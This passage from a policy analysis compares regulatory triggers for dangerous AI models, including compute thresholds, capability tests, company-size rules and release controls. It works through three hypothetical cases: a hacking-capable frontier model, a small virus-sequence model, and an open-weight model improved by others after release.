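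The main limitation of access controls is that someone who cannot get the restricted model may be able to use another. Goemans and colleagues describe a method that combines many attempts at a problem. It let an open-weight model with only about 4 billion weights perform comparably to larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A closed model may still be much better at a dangerous task, but controlling access to it achieves less as the gap narrows.

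### Three cases compared

In this comparison, a large company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company spends several billion dollars a year on AI and has kept the weights private. A research institute trains a model on virus sequences with 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as Evo 2 needed, and plans to publish it. That run would cost about $3 million at the rental price used above.

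Meanwhile, a smaller company has published the weights of a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The company tested it and found no serious danger. Six months later, other people have trained the model further and built better software around it, and it can hack well too.

The compute threshold is 10^26 operations and the company threshold is $1 billion a year. The benchmark measures only hacking. The rule based only on tested capability requires every developer to test for hacking and biological abilities before release, while the layered rule requires those tests only above the compute threshold.

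| Trigger | Large model that can hack | Small biological model | Open-weight model improved by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Fires before training. Officials can prepare, but do not know what the model will do. | Never fires. | Never fires, because the later training adds too little. |
| Benchmark score alone | Fires after training, if the score is honest. The company can still withhold the weights. | Never fires, because the test covers the wrong ability. | Does not fire at release. A later test may, but nobody can recall the copies. |
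| Tested capability alone | Fires after training. The company can still withhold the weights or add safeguards. | May fire before publication, but a realistic test could take months. The institute can still withhold the weights. | Does not fire at release. A later test may, but nobody can recall the copies. |
| Compute, then tests | Compute fires before training and the tests after it. Officials can prepare, then refuse a licence. | Never fires, unless biological models have a lower threshold. | Never fires. Officials can only change the thresholds for later models. |
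| Company-based rule | Applies before training. The company may have to report the ability and limit access. | Never fires. | Never fires, because the company is too small. |
| Temporary list entry | Fires when officials learn of the ability and list the model. They can then refuse licences for the weights. | Can fire if officials learn of the danger before publication. | Cannot reach the published weights. |
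| Release and use | Applies whenever the company gives someone access. It can withdraw online access, but not weights it has handed over. | Applies if the institute must screen recipients. After publication it is too late. | A delay before publication might reveal the danger. Afterwards, cloud providers can stop some users at most. |

Each trigger can work on its own for the large model, so combining them mainly improves the timing. Compute or company size gives officials early warning, and tests later show which dangerous capabilities the model has. A company-based rule can also require better security before the test results arrive, which a rule that waits for those results cannot do.

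The biological model is harder to catch. It is too small to trigger the two rules that start from compute, its institute spends too little to trigger the company-based rule, and the benchmark tests the wrong ability. A lower compute threshold for biology would catch it in principle, but would also cover many harmless laboratories. A temporary list entry could be narrower, but somebody would have to notice the model and persuade three departments to act before the institute published it.

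Combining tests helps least with the open-weight model. The 96% in the opening example depends on the two triggers making unrelated mistakes. Here, the benchmark and the capability tests both miss the danger because the ability does not appear until other people have improved the model. More tests of the original version would not help much if they all used the same methods.

Moving the open-weight model above both the compute and company thresholds would have a limited effect. The developer would have to test it, and it would pass. A company-based rule might then require the developer to report what others had done with the model, so that the developer or the government could be more careful with the next one, but the published copies would remain available.

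At that point the remaining options are defensive. Goemans and colleagues cite the US government's AI Action Plan, under which federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with strong screening. Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still has to obtain the DNA, so a supplier may be able to stop the order even when nobody can withdraw the model. Against hacking, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient, including by widely using the best AI models to defend it.
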